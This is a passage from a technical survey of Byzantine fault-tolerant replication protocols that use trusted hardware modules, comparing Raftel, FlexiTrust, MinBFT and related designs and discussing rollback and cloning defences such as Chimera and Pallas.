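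- Two TEE quorums: five and five out of nine replicas share at least one, and it has a module.
- A TEE quorum and a mixed quorum: five and six out of ten share at least one. It belongs to the TEE quorum, so it has a module.
- Two mixed quorums: six and six out of ten share at least two. Only one replica in the group lacks a module, so at least one of the two has one.

With eight modules and f = 3, a mixed quorum has seven members. Any two mixed quorums share at least four replicas. At most three of these are faulty, so at least one is correct, and the PBFT argument applies.

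If few replicas have modules, the leader may be unable to gather a TEE quorum. With f = 3 and four such replicas, the quorum needs votes from all four. If one of them is slow or silent, the leader has to wait for seven votes from any replicas, with or without modules.

Combining the two kinds of quorum can make the group faster, because a leader can settle a decision with fewer votes if enough replicas with modules respond quickly. It does not make the group more resilient than the better of two simpler arrangements. If n ≥ 3f+1, the group could run PBFT and ignore its modules. If m ≥ 2f+1, the replicas with modules could run MinBFT among themselves and send the results to the others.

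### Separate limits for lies and crashes

A mixed group can do better if its designers have a reason to limit the number of liars separately. Amiri, Maiyya and colleagues (2019), in *SeeMoRe*, consider a company that runs some replicas on its own servers and others on rented ones in a public cloud. They assume that the company's servers can only crash, while the rented ones may be Byzantine. With at most c crashes among the former and b Byzantine faults among the latter, the group needs

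n = 3b + 2c + 1

replicas and quorums of 2b + c + 1. The formula comes from UpRight, a 2009 system that did not distinguish where each kind of fault could occur. It is also the same as 2f + t + 1, with f = b + c and t = b.

For one fault of each kind, this gives six replicas, for example two owned and four rented, while PBFT needs seven to tolerate any two faults. SeeMoRe can use six only because it assumes the two faults never both occur among the rented servers.

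Using its own servers doesn't reduce the number the company has to rent, though. Four rented servers could run PBFT on their own and tolerate one Byzantine fault. In an example from Amiri and colleagues, the company owns two servers, one of which may crash, and up to 30% of the rented servers may be malicious. The company has to rent ten servers. PBFT would also need ten without the company's own machines, since three of the ten may be malicious.

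When one of the company's servers leads, the other replicas can trust it not to send them conflicting proposals. They can therefore send their votes to the leader alone and do not have to compare proposals with each other, so the number of messages grows in proportion to n instead of n². SeeMoRe can also switch to modes that move most of the work, or the leadership, to the rented servers, for example when the company's own are overloaded.

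*Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (Gao, Dang and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to groups where only some replicas have TEEs. Those replicas run the whole protocol inside the TEE, so they are assumed to fail only by crashing, while the others may be Byzantine. The paper's protocol, MRaft, modifies Raft, a widely used crash-tolerant protocol. It gives replicas with TEEs shorter election timeouts, so one of them usually becomes the leader.

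MRaft needs 3f+2 replicas, one more than PBFT, and the extra one is meant to protect elections. Suppose an honest replica that has the latest committed request is disconnected during an election. That leaves f Byzantine replicas, f honest replicas that also have the request, f honest replicas that missed it, and a candidate that missed it too. The candidate can collect 2f+1 votes from itself, the Byzantine replicas and the honest replicas that missed the request, and might then undo the request. MRaft therefore requires 2f+2 votes, at least one of which must come from an honest replica that has the request and will reject an outdated candidate.

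The extra replica does not seem necessary, because the replicas in this scenario already add up to 3f+2. In a group of 3f+1, any two sets of 2f+1 share at least f+1 members, so at least one honest replica that helped commit the request would also be among the voters.

Gao and colleagues tested MRaft in five Azure regions with up to 47 replicas, about half of them with TEEs. It was faster than PBFT for the same f and, surprisingly, faster than Raft running entirely inside TEEs, which needs fewer machines. They measured only normal operation under a leader with a TEE. If a replica without a TEE wins an election, their prototype waits until a replica with one is available.

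### Raftel

Raftel, the protocol that *Breaking Fault Lines* builds around the two kinds of quorum, changes its leader regularly, like HotStuff and Damysus. Each replica with a TEE runs a module called Checker+, which combines Damysus's Checker and Accumulator and certifies at most one proposal per view. As in those protocols, a new leader collects reports from a quorum and proposes a block that extends the newest one reported. The rest of the view depends on the leader:

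- If the leader has a module, no conflicting proposal can exist in this view, so one round of voting is enough. The leader combines a quorum of votes into a certificate, and the replicas execute the block when they receive it.
- If the leader has no module, the replicas go through HotStuff's three rounds of voting before they execute the block.

Leaders send their messages to replicas with modules first, so a TEE quorum is more likely to form before a mixed one. If the previous leader had a module, a new leader can build on that leader's certified proposal instead of collecting a full set of reports.

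Every replica has to know which of the others have modules, or a vote from a replica without one could count towards a TEE quorum. Raftel relies on remote attestation for this, though its prototype omits this step because it is needed only at startup.

A second version, Chained-Raftel, works on several blocks at once. A block from a leader with a module becomes final after one link in the chain. A block from a leader without a module normally needs three links, but it can become final sooner if a leader with a module proposes the next block.

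The researchers tested both versions with Intel SGX on up to 97 cloud machines, with f from 1 to 32 and blocks of 400 transactions. They compared both with HotStuff and with Damysus and Achilles, two protocols that have a TEE in each of their 2f+1 replicas. In the main tests, f+1 of Raftel's 3f+1 replicas had modules, including all the leaders. SGX machines were available in only a few regions, so the researchers added delays to simulate a wide-area network with a round trip of about 100 milliseconds.

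On this network, Raftel reached up to 625 transactions per second, about twice as many as HotStuff, and its latency at f = 32 was 61% lower. It also outperformed Damysus despite having more replicas, because it needs fewer rounds of voting. Chained-Raftel had 19% lower throughput than Achilles, whose leader sends each block to 2f+1 machines instead of 3f+1.

Extra rounds add much less delay on a local network, where Raftel was generally slower than Damysus. Chained-Raftel did better, processing 67,500 transactions per second at f = 32, compared with 79,000 for Achilles. Without any modules, Raftel performed about as well as HotStuff on the simulated wide-area network.

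In a separate local test, the researchers enabled the two improvements one at a time. Having a leader with a module helped slightly more than having smaller quorums, whereas Damysus's tests had suggested that reducing the number of replicas mattered far more than removing a phase. The results are compatible because Raftel's smaller quorums reduce only the number of votes the leader must wait for, and the leader still has to send every block to all 3f+1 replicas.

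These tests measure speed and include no group in which modules raise the number of tolerable faults. HotStuff tolerates the same f faults with the same 3f+1 replicas, without trusted hardware. At f = 32, it needs 65 votes for each decision, while Raftel can decide with 33, but only if the modules behind those votes work correctly.

The researchers also tested crashes, using 25 replicas and a two-second timeout. Throughput recovered 3.3 seconds after a leader with a module crashed and 3.7 seconds after a leader without one did. They did not test replicas that equivocate.

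Raftel's fault model assumes that an attacker who controls the host cannot extract the module's keys or make it run different code. It leaves out rollback and cloning, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as memory access patterns. *Breaking Fault Lines* treats rollback as a separate problem that existing defences can solve with some added overhead but no change to the quorums.

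Defending against rollback and cloning may reduce performance considerably. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with Raftel, reports that existing defences either slow normal operation or lengthen recovery. Rollback and cloning would also affect the bound, because a replica that can roll back or clone its module may be able to equivocate again. If this happened to one of the nine modules in the group of ten, the group could tolerate only three faults, as if it had eight modules.

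## Are fewer replicas worth the cost in speed?

A service that must tolerate three Byzantine faults needs seven replicas if they all have trusted modules and ten if they don't. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2023 that using three fewer replicas usually isn't worthwhile. In their view, protocols with 2f+1 replicas can leave clients waiting for replies, become unsafe if a module restarts from old state, and process fewer requests than protocols with 3f+1. They proposed keeping all 3f+1 replicas and using the modules to increase speed instead.

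Bessani and colleagues, who include designers of MinBFT, CheapBFT, Hybster and Damysus, published a reply in December 2023. *IEEE Transactions on Computers* accepted it in 2026, according to the University of Bamberg's *Publication @ IEEE TC 2026*.

### Replies that do not arrive

With 2f+1 replicas, f+1 votes are enough to execute a request. However, f of those votes may come from faulty replicas that never answer the client. Only one correct replica is then certain to reply, but the client needs f+1 matching replies.

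Gupta and colleagues show how this can happen in MinBFT. Suppose there are three replicas, a faulty leader L and two correct replicas, A and B:

1. A client sends request x to all three. L has its module certify a proposal for x and sends it only to A.
2. A now has two votes for x, L's and its own. It executes x and replies to the client. It also sends its commit message to B, but the network delays it.
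3. L does not reply. The client has one reply and needs two, so after a timeout it contacts all the replicas again. A repeats its answer.
4. B has received no proposal for x, so its timer runs out and it votes to replace L. A view change takes two votes. L stays silent, and A sees no reason to replace a leader whose request it has just executed.
5. A's commit message finally reaches B. B has already voted to leave the current view and discards it.

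No correct replica has executed anything but x in this slot, so the protocol is still safe. The client is stuck, however, because B no longer accepts messages from the old view. If B did, it would execute x and send the second reply.

With 3f+1 replicas and quorums of 2f+1, at least f+1 members of each quorum are correct, which is as many as the client needs. Gupta and colleagues consider several repairs for the smaller group and find that each adds delay or communication. Periodic checkpoints would eventually bring B up to date, but the client might have to wait a long time for the next one. A could send the client proof that the group has committed x, and the client could forward it to B, which would add a round trip. The client cannot simply accept A's result along with the proof, because the proof covers only the order of the request and a faulty replica could attach a false result. Or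 A could send the proof to the other replicas itself, which would add another round of messages from every replica to every other.

Bessani and colleagues agree that the problem is real but explain it differently. State machine replication requires every correct replica to process the same sequence of requests. Most practical protocols guarantee only that enough replicas execute each request, and use checkpoints to update the rest. This is a problem when a client waits for n − f matching replies, because all the correct replicas then have to answer. In a group of 2f+1, n − f happens to equal f+1. PBFT has the same weakness if it lets clients read data without running the agreement protocol, because they must then wait for 2f+1 replies. Researchers described that case in 2021.

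Their preferred repair is the last one that Gupta and colleagues rejected: each replica that decides on a request forwards the decision with its proof. They calculated what this would add to MinBFT if replicas agree on batches of 500 requests:

| Increase over plain MinBFT | f = 10 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per request | 2% | 5% |
| Bandwidth, 1 kB requests | 3% | 23% |
| Bandwidth, 256-byte requests | 10% | 89% |

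The extra messages are few, but each is large because it carries f+1 signed commit messages as proof. Threshold signatures, which combine many signatures into one of fixed size, would shrink them. A replica can also wait briefly before forwarding a decision, to see whether the others have already reached it. Without faults or long delays, it would then not need to forward anything. The leader, usually the busiest replica, neither sends nor receives these messages.

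Alternatively, the leader can execute each request first and propose the result along with it. The other replicas check the result before they vote, so the client needs only one reply with f+1 votes attached.

Adding replicas does not always remove the problem. In Flexi-ZZ, one of the two protocols that Gupta and colleagues propose, clients wait for 2f+1 matching replies from 3f+1 replicas, which is again n − f. With four replicas, a faulty leader L can send its proposal to two correct replicas, A and B, but not to the third, C, and not answer the client. The client then gets two replies but needs three. C votes to replace L, but one vote is too few. Going by the published description, this client is as stuck as MinBFT's, even though the network has not delayed any messages.

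### Do counters force replicas to work in sequence?

PBFT replicas can work on many requests at once and finish them in any order, as long as they execute them in the right one. Gupta and colleagues argue that trusted counters rule this out. If a replica receives the proposal for slot 6 first and certifies its vote, it can no longer vote for slot 5. The replicas must therefore take the slots one after another, which limits throughput to

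batch size / (number of phases × round-trip time).

With batches of 100 requests, two phases and a round trip of 1 millisecond, the limit is 50,000 requests per second. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the limit drops to 500 requests per second.

The formula assumes that the leader waits for a phase to end before it starts on the next batch, and that each phase takes a round trip. Bessani and colleagues point out that these assumptions describe protocols modelled on HotStuff, such as Damysus, in which the leader sends a message and collects the votes in every phase. In MinBFT and other protocols modelled on PBFT, a phase is a single step, and the leader can use pipelining, which means sending proposals 41, 42 and 43 without waiting for any votes.

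The example with slots 5 and 6 also fits A2M-PBFT-EA, which ties log positions to slots, better than it fits MinBFT. A MinBFT replica that receives proposal 42 before 41 has to hold it until 41 arrives, but it would have to execute 41 first anyway. Protocols that tie numbers to slots can still use pipelining if they have a separate counter for each phase. A module could also track which numbers in a limited range it has used and assign them in any order, though this would take more memory. Bessani and colleagues know of no detailed study of such a module.

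If a single module is too slow, a replica can use several, as Hybster does. Bessani and colleagues cite measurements in which Hybster's counters together issued more than a million certificates on four processor cores.

Gupta and colleagues' experiments also count against their claim that 2f+1 protocols are inherently sequential. They built a version of A2M-PBFT-EA that handles several requests in parallel with 2f+1 replicas. Its throughput was at most 6% higher, because the replicas were now waiting for their modules. So having only 2f+1 replicas does not prevent parallel work, although a slow module can remove nearly all of its benefit.

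Leinweber and Hartenstein's later tests also support this. Over their slowest links, MinBFT completed decisions more often than once per round trip, which would have been impossible if the leader had waited for votes on one block before proposing the next.

### FlexiTrust

FlexiTrust, the alternative from Gupta and colleagues, converts protocols with 2f+1 replicas into protocols that have 3f+1 replicas but use their modules less. Only the leader calls its module, once for each batch of requests, and the module itself assigns the next number. The other replicas only check the leader's certificate. Quorums grow to 2f+1.

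Flexi-BFT is the version based on MinBFT. For example, with f = 1 and four replicas, the leader's module assigns number 41 to request x, and the leader sends the proposal and certificate to the other three. Each replica that accepts the proposal sends a vote with an ordinary signature to all the others. A replica that has three matching votes executes x once it has executed all earlier requests, and the client waits for two matching replies. As in MinBFT, the leader's certificate makes PBFT's prepare phase unnecessary. The votes don't need certificates because any two quorums of three share at least two replicas, and at least one of those is correct.

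The modules therefore save Flexi-BFT a phase but no machines. Every replica that may become leader still needs one.

Flexi-ZZ is the version based on MinZyzzyva, and its replicas also execute requests before agreeing on them. To finish quickly, a MinZyzzyva client needs matching replies from every replica, while a Flexi-ZZ client needs them from only 2f+1 out of 3f+1, so Flexi-ZZ's fast path still works when f replicas other than the leader are silent.

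*DuoBFT* (2020) had already put modules into a group of 3f+1 replicas for a different purpose. Its replicas use the modules to decide with smaller quorums, and also collect the larger quorums that an ordinary Byzantine protocol requires.

Gupta and colleagues tested FlexiTrust on 16-core Oracle cloud machines, using up to 97 replicas and 80,000 clients. The replicas ran a key-value store with 600,000 records, and the trusted counters ran in SGX enclaves that did not protect the counters against restarts from old state. All the protocols shared one code base and used pipelining. They reported that FlexiTrust achieved up to 185% more throughput than 2f+1 protocols and up to 100% more than protocols without trusted modules.

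The gains over the most similar protocols were smaller. In the main test with f = 8 (17 replicas for the 2f+1 protocols and 25 for the others), Flexi-BFT's throughput was up to 87% higher than MinBFT's, and Flexi-ZZ's was up to 77% higher than MinZyzzyva's. Flexi-BFT was up to 22% faster than PBFT, and Flexi-ZZ was up to 58% faster. PBFT was faster than every 2f+1 protocol in the test, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to PBFT's parallelism and to the time the 2f+1 protocols spend on their modules. With parallel processing switched off, Flexi-BFT was 33% slower than MinZyzzyva.

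### Gaps in the description

Bessani and colleagues also question whether FlexiTrust is safe as described. They do not claim to have found a definite error, because the two protocols exist only as prose and partial pseudocode.

The main concern is that a new leader creates a new counter, and the description of FlexiTrust does not explain how the other replicas identify the current one. A faulty leader with two counters could therefore certify both x and y as number 1. Hybster avoids this by including the view number in each certificate's identifier, so every replica can determine in advance which identifier to expect. FlexiTrust's call for creating a counter takes only a starting value, and the module seems to choose the counter's name.

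The larger quorums would still stop x and y from both gathering three votes in the same view, but they would not make a change of leader safe. Suppose L sends x to A and B, and y to C. A receives votes for x from L, B and itself, and executes x, but B does not receive enough votes to do so. The next leader then hears from L, B and C. B presents a certificate for x, C presents an equally valid one for y, and L claims to have voted for y. The next leader cannot tell from these reports that A has already executed x.

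PBFT avoids this because a replica can report a request as prepared only if 2f+1 replicas have backed it. Gupta and colleagues describe Flexi-BFT's view change as identical to PBFT's, but Flexi-BFT's replicas report requests that only the leader's module has certified. Bessani and colleagues doubt that a view change designed for three phases works unchanged with two. They also note that the new leader's opening message, which sets the point where replicas resume, does not seem to carry a certificate from the leader's module, so a faulty leader could send different versions of it.

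A rule that ties each view to one counter would probably fix the first problem. The speed measurements don't depend on this fix, because these problems involve faulty leaders and the tests had none.

### Counting resources

More replicas might be a fair price if each machine did more useful work. Gupta and colleagues divided total throughput by the number of machines:

| f | Flexi-ZZ: replicas | Requests per second per replica | MinZyzzyva: replicas | Requests per second per replica | Flexi-ZZ's advantage |
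|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 15,813 | 9 | 12,431 | 27% |
| 8 | 25 | 7,570 | 17 | 5,329 | 42% |
| 16 | 49 | 2,462 | 33 | 2,038 | 21% |
| 24 | 73 | 1,341 | 49 | 1,002 | 34% |
| 32 | 97 | 834 | 65 | 640 | 30% |

(They put the advantage at up to 30%, although their figures for f = 8 and f = 24 give more.)

Bessani and colleagues think this result comes from the implementation. They counted what each protocol has to do for one decision when there are no faults and no delays:

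| | PBFT | Flexi-BFT | MinBFT | Zyzzyva | Flexi-ZZ | MinZyzzyva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the leader handles (approx.) | 6f | 3f | 2f | 3f | 3f | 2f |
| Signatures the busiest replica makes or checks | 1 + 2f | 1 + 2f | 1 + f | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Module calls, one after another | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For f = 8, a Flexi-BFT leader handles about 24 messages, compared with 16 for a MinBFT leader. The busiest replica makes or checks 17 signatures in Flexi-BFT and 9 in MinBFT. The Flexi-BFT leader also has to send each proposal to f more replicas, which takes up to 50% more bandwidth. Flexi-BFT does better only in module calls, and with pipelining a MinBFT leader can certify its next proposal while the other replicas are still certifying their votes on the last one.

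The table shows which protocol should perform better if the network or the processors are the bottleneck. In the FlexiTrust tests, apparently neither was. Gupta and colleagues write that the 2f+1 replicas never ran at full capacity. Bessani and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the network because the leader's extra bandwidth use had no visible effect on the results. FlexiTrust replicas also return the client's whole request along with the result, and this apparent burden had no visible effect either. An operator whose machines are idle half the time gains nothing from a protocol that uses less of their capacity, so the measured advantage could be real for that workload and still disappear under a heavier one.

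A larger group has an advantage when replicas can share out work that only some of them need to do. If results are large, for example, one replica can send the full result and the others only a hash of it. With 3f+1 replicas, each has to send a full result less often. The same applies to designs in which only f+1 replicas execute each request. Bessani and colleagues accept both cases but point out that neither is related to trusted modules.

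### Module speed, batch size and distance

The result also depends on how long a module takes to issue a certificate. Gupta and colleagues varied this delay in a group of 97 replicas. PBFT, which needs no modules, handled 40,000 requests per second in this setting.

| Time per module call | Flexi-ZZ | MinZyzzyva | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 87,000 | 49,000 | 39,000 |
| 1.5 ms | 67,000 | 48,000 | 37,000 |
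| 2 ms | 50,000 | 47,000 | 35,000 |
| 2.5 ms | 40,000 | 40,000 | 34,000 |
| 3 ms | 34,000 | 33,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 ms | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 ms | 993 | 959 | 994 |

Flexi-ZZ is much faster than the others when a module call takes 1 millisecond, but its lead over MinZyzzyva is almost gone at 2. From 3 milliseconds on, all three protocols are slower than PBFT and about equally fast. A module that takes 10 milliseconds can certify 100 batches per second, or 10,000 requests at 100 per batch, whether one replica calls its module or all of them do. This supports the argument that calls on different machines can overlap. It also weakens one of the main reasons for FlexiTrust, which was that using the module less often would make slow, restart-proof counters practical. According to Gupta and colleagues, such counters took 30 to 187 milliseconds with SGX and 80 to 200 with a TPM, and a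 newer software service needed less than 10. Flexi-ZZ would still save some waiting time for each request, because it makes one call where MinBFT makes two in a row.

Larger batches raise the limit, as MinBFT's tests with a TPM showed, but every client then has to wait for its batch. Batches also spread the work of forwarding decisions over more requests.

Distance should slow the smaller group less, because its leader needs votes from just over half of the replicas instead of two-thirds, and so can wait for fewer distant ones. The FlexiTrust tests do not settle whether it does. Gupta and colleagues spread 41 or 61 replicas over six regions from San Jose to Marseille and found that adding regions made little difference because, they say, the leader in San Jose had to wait only for replicas in North America. This explanation can hold for the group of 41, which needed 21 votes and had about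 that many replicas in the three North American regions. The group of 61 needed 41 votes and, if evenly spread, had only about 30 replicas there, so its leader would also have had to wait for replicas elsewhere.

PBFT's win over the 2f+1 protocols also conflicts with other teams' measurements. Hybster outperformed a version of PBFT with the same parallel structure, and MinBFT reached a higher peak throughput than PBFT in tests by Veronese and colleagues. The FlexiTrust tests did not include Hybster, although it is the 2f+1 protocol built for parallel work. But several people who signed the reply also designed Hybster and MinBFT, so each side's measurements favor its own protocols. The reply warns that "almost anything can be shown" with research prototypes, and it contains no new speed measurements.

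*Fides* (2025) tests a protocol from a different family, the leaderless protocols, which include NxBFT. With f = 10, turning on only the trusted counter raised throughput by 167.3% and cut latency by 54.3% compared with the same system without trusted components. A counter can therefore speed up a protocol considerably, but this comparison doesn't show whether MinBFT or Flexi-BFT makes better use of one.

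These measurements don't change the number of machines needed, and Bessani and colleagues stress that hardware is only part of what a replica costs. Someone has to manage each replica, and systems different enough to fail independently are limited in number and expensive to maintain. A company that can find only seven independent operators cannot run Flexi-BFT with f = 3, which requires ten replicas.

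## What happens when a module restarts from old state?

The protocols with 2f+1 replicas are safe only if a module never certifies two messages with the same counter value. After a restart, a module usually gets its last counter value from a sealed file on the host's disk. Sealing proves that the file is genuine, but not that it is the newest one.

Suppose the module seals its state at counter value 40 and again at 41, and a faulty host keeps both files. If the host restarts the enclave and supplies the older file, the module accepts it, continues from 40 and assigns 41 a second time, to a different message. In this rollback attack, the host needs only an old file and the ability to restart the enclave, and doesn't have to steal a key or break any cryptography.

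### Two requests in one slot

Gupta and colleagues show what a rollback does to MinBFT. Take three replicas, a faulty leader L and two correct peers, A and B:

1. L has its module certify request x as number 1 and sends the proposal only to A.
2. A has two votes for x, L's and its own, so it executes x. L and A both reply to the client, which accepts the result. The network delays A's messages to B.
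3. L restarts its module from a file saved before step 1. The module certifies request y as number 1, and L sends this proposal only to B.
4. B has never seen a certificate from L with number 1, so it finds nothing wrong. It executes y with L's vote and its own, and the client that sent y also gets two matching replies.

A and B are both correct, but they have executed different requests in slot 1. When A's messages arrive, B will hold two certificates with the same number. These prove that L cheated, but both clients have already accepted their results.

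The attack also works in larger groups, and the leader still has to roll back only its own module. The leader and the f correct replicas that missed x supply the f+1 votes that y needs.

### Two copies of one module

A host can get the same result by starting two copies of the module from the same file. One copy certifies x as number 41 for A, and the other certifies y as number 41 for B. This is cloning, which some papers call forking. Checking whether the file is up to date doesn't prevent this, because the file was up to date when both copies loaded it.

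*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that much earlier work considers only old files, not cloning. For example, the protocols Engraft (2022) and Achilles (2025) assume that each replica runs a single enclave but do not enforce this. Liu and colleagues also exclude cloning from their fault model, because they consider it a separate problem that a TPM can help to solve.

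### Which comes first, the counter or the file?

A module can detect an old file by using a hardware counter that keeps its value without power, such as the one in a TPM. The module increments this counter at every update and seals the new value together with its state. After a restart, it compares the sealed value with the counter and rejects the file if they differ.

Incrementing the counter and saving the file are two separate steps, however, and the machine may crash between them. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma:

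- If the module increments the counter first, a crash can leave the counter at 42 while the newest file contains 41. This looks exactly like a rollback, so the module must reject the file, and the replica cannot recover.
- If the module saves the file first, a crash can leave the counter at 41 even though a file for 42 exists. The file for 41 still matches the counter, so the host can return that one and erase the latest update.

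Even without a crash at the wrong moment, the counter can only show that a file is old. It cannot restore the missing state.

Hardware counters are also slow. According to Liu and colleagues, a TPM counter takes about 97 milliseconds to update and 35 to read. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) adds that these counters use flash memory, which wears out quickly with frequent writes, and that Intel has withdrawn support for the ones in SGX.

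Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to recover a restarted module. ROTE (2017) and Narrator (2022) store counter values outside the replica, RR (2023) treats rollback as a separate type of fault, and Achilles has the module recover from its peers. Pallas and Chimera, both from 2026, combine several techniques.

| Defence | What a restarted module relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
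| Counting a restart as a fault | Nothing, because it never votes again | Each restart uses up one of the f faults |
| Hardware counter | Its own file, checked against the counter | Slow updates, and a crash can block recovery |
| ROTE, Narrator | A record kept outside the replica | Extra messages for every update |
| RR | Its own file, which it treats as suspect until peers confirm it | Larger quorums after restarts |
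| Achilles | The memory of its peers | The replica must sit out some views |
| Chimera | A counter for its votes and peers for its log | A counter update for every new view |
| Pallas | The group's agreement to admit it | Two more replicas for each module that may be down at once |

### Saving nothing, or letting peers remember

The simplest defence is to save nothing and never readmit a restarted module. For example, the module could create a new signing key each time it starts, while its peers accept only the key it announced during setup. This would also stop cloning, since each copy would have its own key. But a replica that restarts then counts as permanently faulty. In a group of three, one reboot leaves the group unable to tolerate a real fault, and a second reboot stops the service. Decouchant and colleagues object that such a group needs far more replicas to keep running for long.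 Bessani and colleagues dispute that rollback is a real problem for the best current designs.

ROTE lets replicas return after a restart. Whenever an enclave updates its counter, it sends the new value to enclaves on other machines, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. Keshavarzi and colleagues describe each update as two rounds of messages. In the first, a quorum stores the new value, and in the second, the enclave reads the value back from the same quorum to check that it is still there. This protocol is safe, but an update can get stuck if a member of the quorum crashes between the rounds, because a different replica cannot take its place.

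Narrator uses an external blockchain to close a gap in ROTE's startup procedure. A later version, Narrator-Pro, needs only one round of messages per update. LCM (Lightweight Collective Memory, 2017) is designed to detect both rollback and cloning.

Even one extra round considerably slows a protocol that certifies every vote. Liu and colleagues built a version of Raft, a crash-tolerant protocol, that protects every log entry with a software counter. The counter takes two rounds to update, and with it each transaction took five rounds of communication.

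Achilles avoids this overhead during normal operation because its modules do not save their state. After a restart, a module rebuilds its state from f+1 other replicas. These replicas can supply the requests that the group has agreed on, because every replica keeps those, but they cannot reliably supply the module's own votes from before the crash, because its last vote may not have reached any of the replicas that respond.

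The module therefore works out the latest view in which it could have voted and waits until the group has passed that view. Liu and colleagues' Raft version of this method skips two views. Two views pass quickly in protocols that change the leader with every block, but a Raft leader stays in place until it fails, so the wait can last from tens of seconds to days.

### Protecting votes and logs separately

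Chimera, the framework by Liu and colleagues, runs a complete crash-tolerant protocol inside a TEE on each of 2f+1 machines, as Engraft does. After a restart, a replica uses a counter to check that its vote is current and restores everything else from its peers. The peers have copies of its log, which changes with every request. Only the replica itself stores its current view and its vote in that view, but these rarely change, so the counter rarely needs updating.

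Chimera also resolves the dilemma between the counter and the file by raising the view number and the counter together, always by one. Suppose both are at 7, and another replica asks for a vote in view 8. The module raises the counter to 8, saves a file containing view 8 and its vote, and only then sends the vote. If it crashes before saving the file, it restarts with the counter at 8 and a file for view 7. The module can't distinguish this crash from the host supplying an old file, but the same response works in both cases. It sets its view to 8, casts no vote in that view, and can vote again from view 9 on.

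This works because missing one vote does little harm. The method would not help MinBFT much, since a MinBFT module raises its counter with every message it certifies.

A second counter records whether the replica was the leader when it crashed, so a former leader can resume its role without waiting for an election. It moves to a new view, collects replies from f+1 replicas and adopts the most up-to-date log among them. Each replica that replies can no longer vote for any other replica in that view.

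Liu and colleagues tested recovery in a group of 21 machines on a local network. They shut down ten of them and restarted them with 5 GB of log data each:

| Recovery method | Time until a replica was back |
|---|---|
| Saved file without rollback protection | 6.15 s |
| Counter for every update | 6.32 s |
| Chimera | 6.43 s, or 18.01 s if it first had to catch up over the network |
| Recovery from peers, as in Achilles | 24.53 s plus two views |
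| Rejoining as a new member | 117.02 s |

In normal operation, Chimera's throughput was about 10% higher than that of the unprotected version over a simulated wide-area network, and 68% higher on a local network with f = 1. The gain comes from how Chimera writes its logs, not from its rollback protection. Chimera replicas write their logs to disk in the background, while the unprotected version waits for the disk. This design relies on the assumption that at most f replicas are down at once. A power cut that hit all the machines together could erase requests already committed.

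### One live module per replica

Pallas is a version of Damysus that withstands both rollback and cloning. Its fault model separates two numbers. Up to f replicas are Byzantine, and their hosts may roll back or clone their modules at will. In addition, up to u modules on honest replicas may be down at the same time because an attacker has crashed them. The attacker can move on to other honest replicas once the first ones have recovered. The group needs

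N = 2(f+u) + 1

replicas, with quorums of f+u+1. For one Byzantine replica and one crashed module, that is five replicas and quorums of three.

Pallas does not try to recover a module's old counter. It treats every restarted module as a new one and makes sure that only one module per replica can vote in any view. To do this, it groups views into sessions of f+u+1 views each. A module joins as follows:

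1. When it starts, the module picks a nonce that identifies this particular copy. It cannot vote yet.
2. The module signs a join request containing its nonce and the session it wants to join. The host sends the request to all the replicas.
3. The leader puts the request in a block, and the replicas agree on it as they would on any client's transaction. They accept only one request per replica and session. The session number must also be higher than in that replica's earlier requests, or someone could replay an old request to push out a working module.
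4. At the end of the session, the replicas run Aegis, a procedure that moves them all to the next session together. A quorum of modules signs the list of newly admitted nonces.
5. A new module may vote if its nonce is on this list. A module that took part in the previous session may continue if the list contains no replacement for it.

Suppose L's module has certified x and L restarts it to get a conflicting certificate for y. The new copy cannot vote in the current session, and votes from a later session do not count in this one. If L starts two copies, each picks its own nonce, and the group admits at most one.

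L might also try to keep the old copy running beside its replacement by hiding the new list from the old copy. The old copy then stays in the old session, and it cannot rejoin later, because a running module may move only to the session directly after its own.

The replicas have to agree on join requests before the session ends. Aegis lets several leaders start the same session change in case one is faulty. If each leader could choose which modules to admit, two leaders might admit different copies of the same module.

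### What Pallas costs

A group that counted every restart as a permanent fault would also need 2(f+u)+1 replicas to survive f Byzantine faults and u restarts, but u would limit the restarts over the system's whole lifetime. In Pallas, u limits only how many modules are down at once, so every replica can restart many times.

If more than u modules crash together, the Byzantine replicas can stay silent and prevent any quorum from forming. Pallas has an emergency procedure for this case, in which the hosts elect a new set of modules without using the old ones. To find the latest block safely, a host needs signed reports from 2f+u+1 replicas. It can count on replies from only N − f = f+2u+1 of them, so the procedure works only if u is at least f. The group then needs at least 4f+1 replicas, or five for f = 1. PBFT tolerates one Byzantine fault with four replicas and no modules. To tolerate one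 Byzantine fault and one crash at the same time, a protocol without modules would need six replicas, by the formula 3b+2c+1 that SeeMoRe uses.

An attacker can also halt the group by crashing modules faster than they can rejoin. In the worst case, a module waits about one full session to rejoin. Decouchant and colleagues calculate from measured block times that this wait lasts 0.12 to 0.14 seconds with 7 replicas and 13 to 40 seconds with 41.

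The tests of Pallas ran on Amazon cloud machines in four European regions, and in eight regions across Europe and the United States. The abstract reports gains of up to 41% in throughput and 29% in latency over existing protocols. These figures come from European tests with empty transactions and no crashes, in which a version of Damysus protected by ROTE had 41% lower throughput and 29% higher latency than Pallas. Relative to that version of Damysus, Pallas had about 69% higher throughput and about 22% lower latency.

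The table shows how two alternatives compared with Pallas in all four crash-free settings. The second alternative is a version of Damysus with 3f+1 replicas, modelled on Flexi-BFT:

| Setting | Damysus with ROTE: throughput | Latency | Damysus with 3f+1 replicas: throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, empty transactions | −41% | +29% | −33% | +25% |
| Europe, 256 bytes | −24% | +18% | −45% | +31% |
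| Worldwide, empty transactions | −52% | +34% | −50% | +32% |
| Worldwide, 256 bytes | −29% | +22% | −63% | +36% |

ROTE's disadvantage is greatest with empty transactions, probably because its extra messages take the same time whatever the block size. The larger group loses more performance with full blocks, which its leader has to send to more machines. Pallas performed almost as well as plain Damysus, which has no rollback protection. In all these tests u was zero, so Pallas needed only 2f+1 replicas.

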